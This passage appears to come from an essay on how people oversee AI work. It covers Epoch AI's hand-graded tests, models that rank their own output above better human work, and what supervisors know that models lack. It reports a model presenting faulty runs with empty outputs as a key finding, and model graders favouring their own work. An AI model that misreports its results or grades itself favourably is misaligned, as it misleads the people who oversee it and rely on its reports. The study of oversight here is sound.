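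### Work that an expert has to grade

Without such a check, people have to judge the work themselves. In Epoch AI's tests, staff graded the models' work by hand, against the standard they would apply to a colleague. In the November tests, Hong found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The hand grading therefore showed a difference that was obvious to people who do the work but had not appeared in automatically scored tests.

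*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the October round, reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. A supervisor therefore can't treat a score of 65% as permission to accept two-thirds of the work unread. Somebody has to find and fix each mistake, which requires roughly the skill needed to do the task.

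One of those mistakes came from a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The mistake would have been easy to miss in the write-up, where the result looked plausible, but someone who checked the empty runs and knew what the limit was for would have seen that the setup was faulty.

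Supervisors can't yet hand this grading to another model without checking its grades. In the November tests, models ranked their own output above better human work, and a second opinion from a model with that bias is worth less than it seems. Models may still be useful for finding specific faults that a person can quickly confirm, such as a run with no answer.

The boundary also moves. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Charts suit partial automation because an employee can see at a glance whether one is acceptable.

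### What the supervisor still knows

Auditors know the client better than a valuer does, and they decide what is material. A person who supervises an AI system has comparable advantages in three situations, none of which is guaranteed to arise.

The clearest case of a supervisor being able to judge work they couldn't do is when they wanted the work done in the first place. Mathematicians who have spent years on a conjecture know what it should say, so they can check the statement in Lean even if they could never have found the proof. Similarly, Epoch's staff know what their charts are for, so when Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of the house style, an employee could reject it without being a better programmer. Supervisors can also decide which errors matter, because that depends on how the answer will be used.

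A supervisor may also know facts that the model doesn't have. An auditor who has visited a half-empty factory has reason to doubt a forecast of 10% growth, even if the spreadsheet supports it. This advantage shrinks as people give models more of the record. A system that has processed every contract, budget and email may have more information about the client than the audit team does. The team would then have only the things nobody wrote down, which can still be important, such as a finance director becoming evasive when asked about a forecast.

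The person may also know something about the subject that the model gets wrong. This kind of knowledge is the least durable of the three, because a newer model may have it too.

Many of the people who rate answers for training have none of these. They judge an answer to a stranger's question on an unfamiliar subject, without knowing what it will be used for. The participants who questioned a model about contract law and Lojban were in that position, and so is a rater choosing between two long medical answers. These people are more like an auditor who has never met the client and doesn't know the level of materiality than like the auditors in most of the research.

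Even a real advantage helps supervisors only if they have time to use it. Wen and colleagues gave their raters the passage each question was about, so the raters could have looked up the answer. But they had only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.
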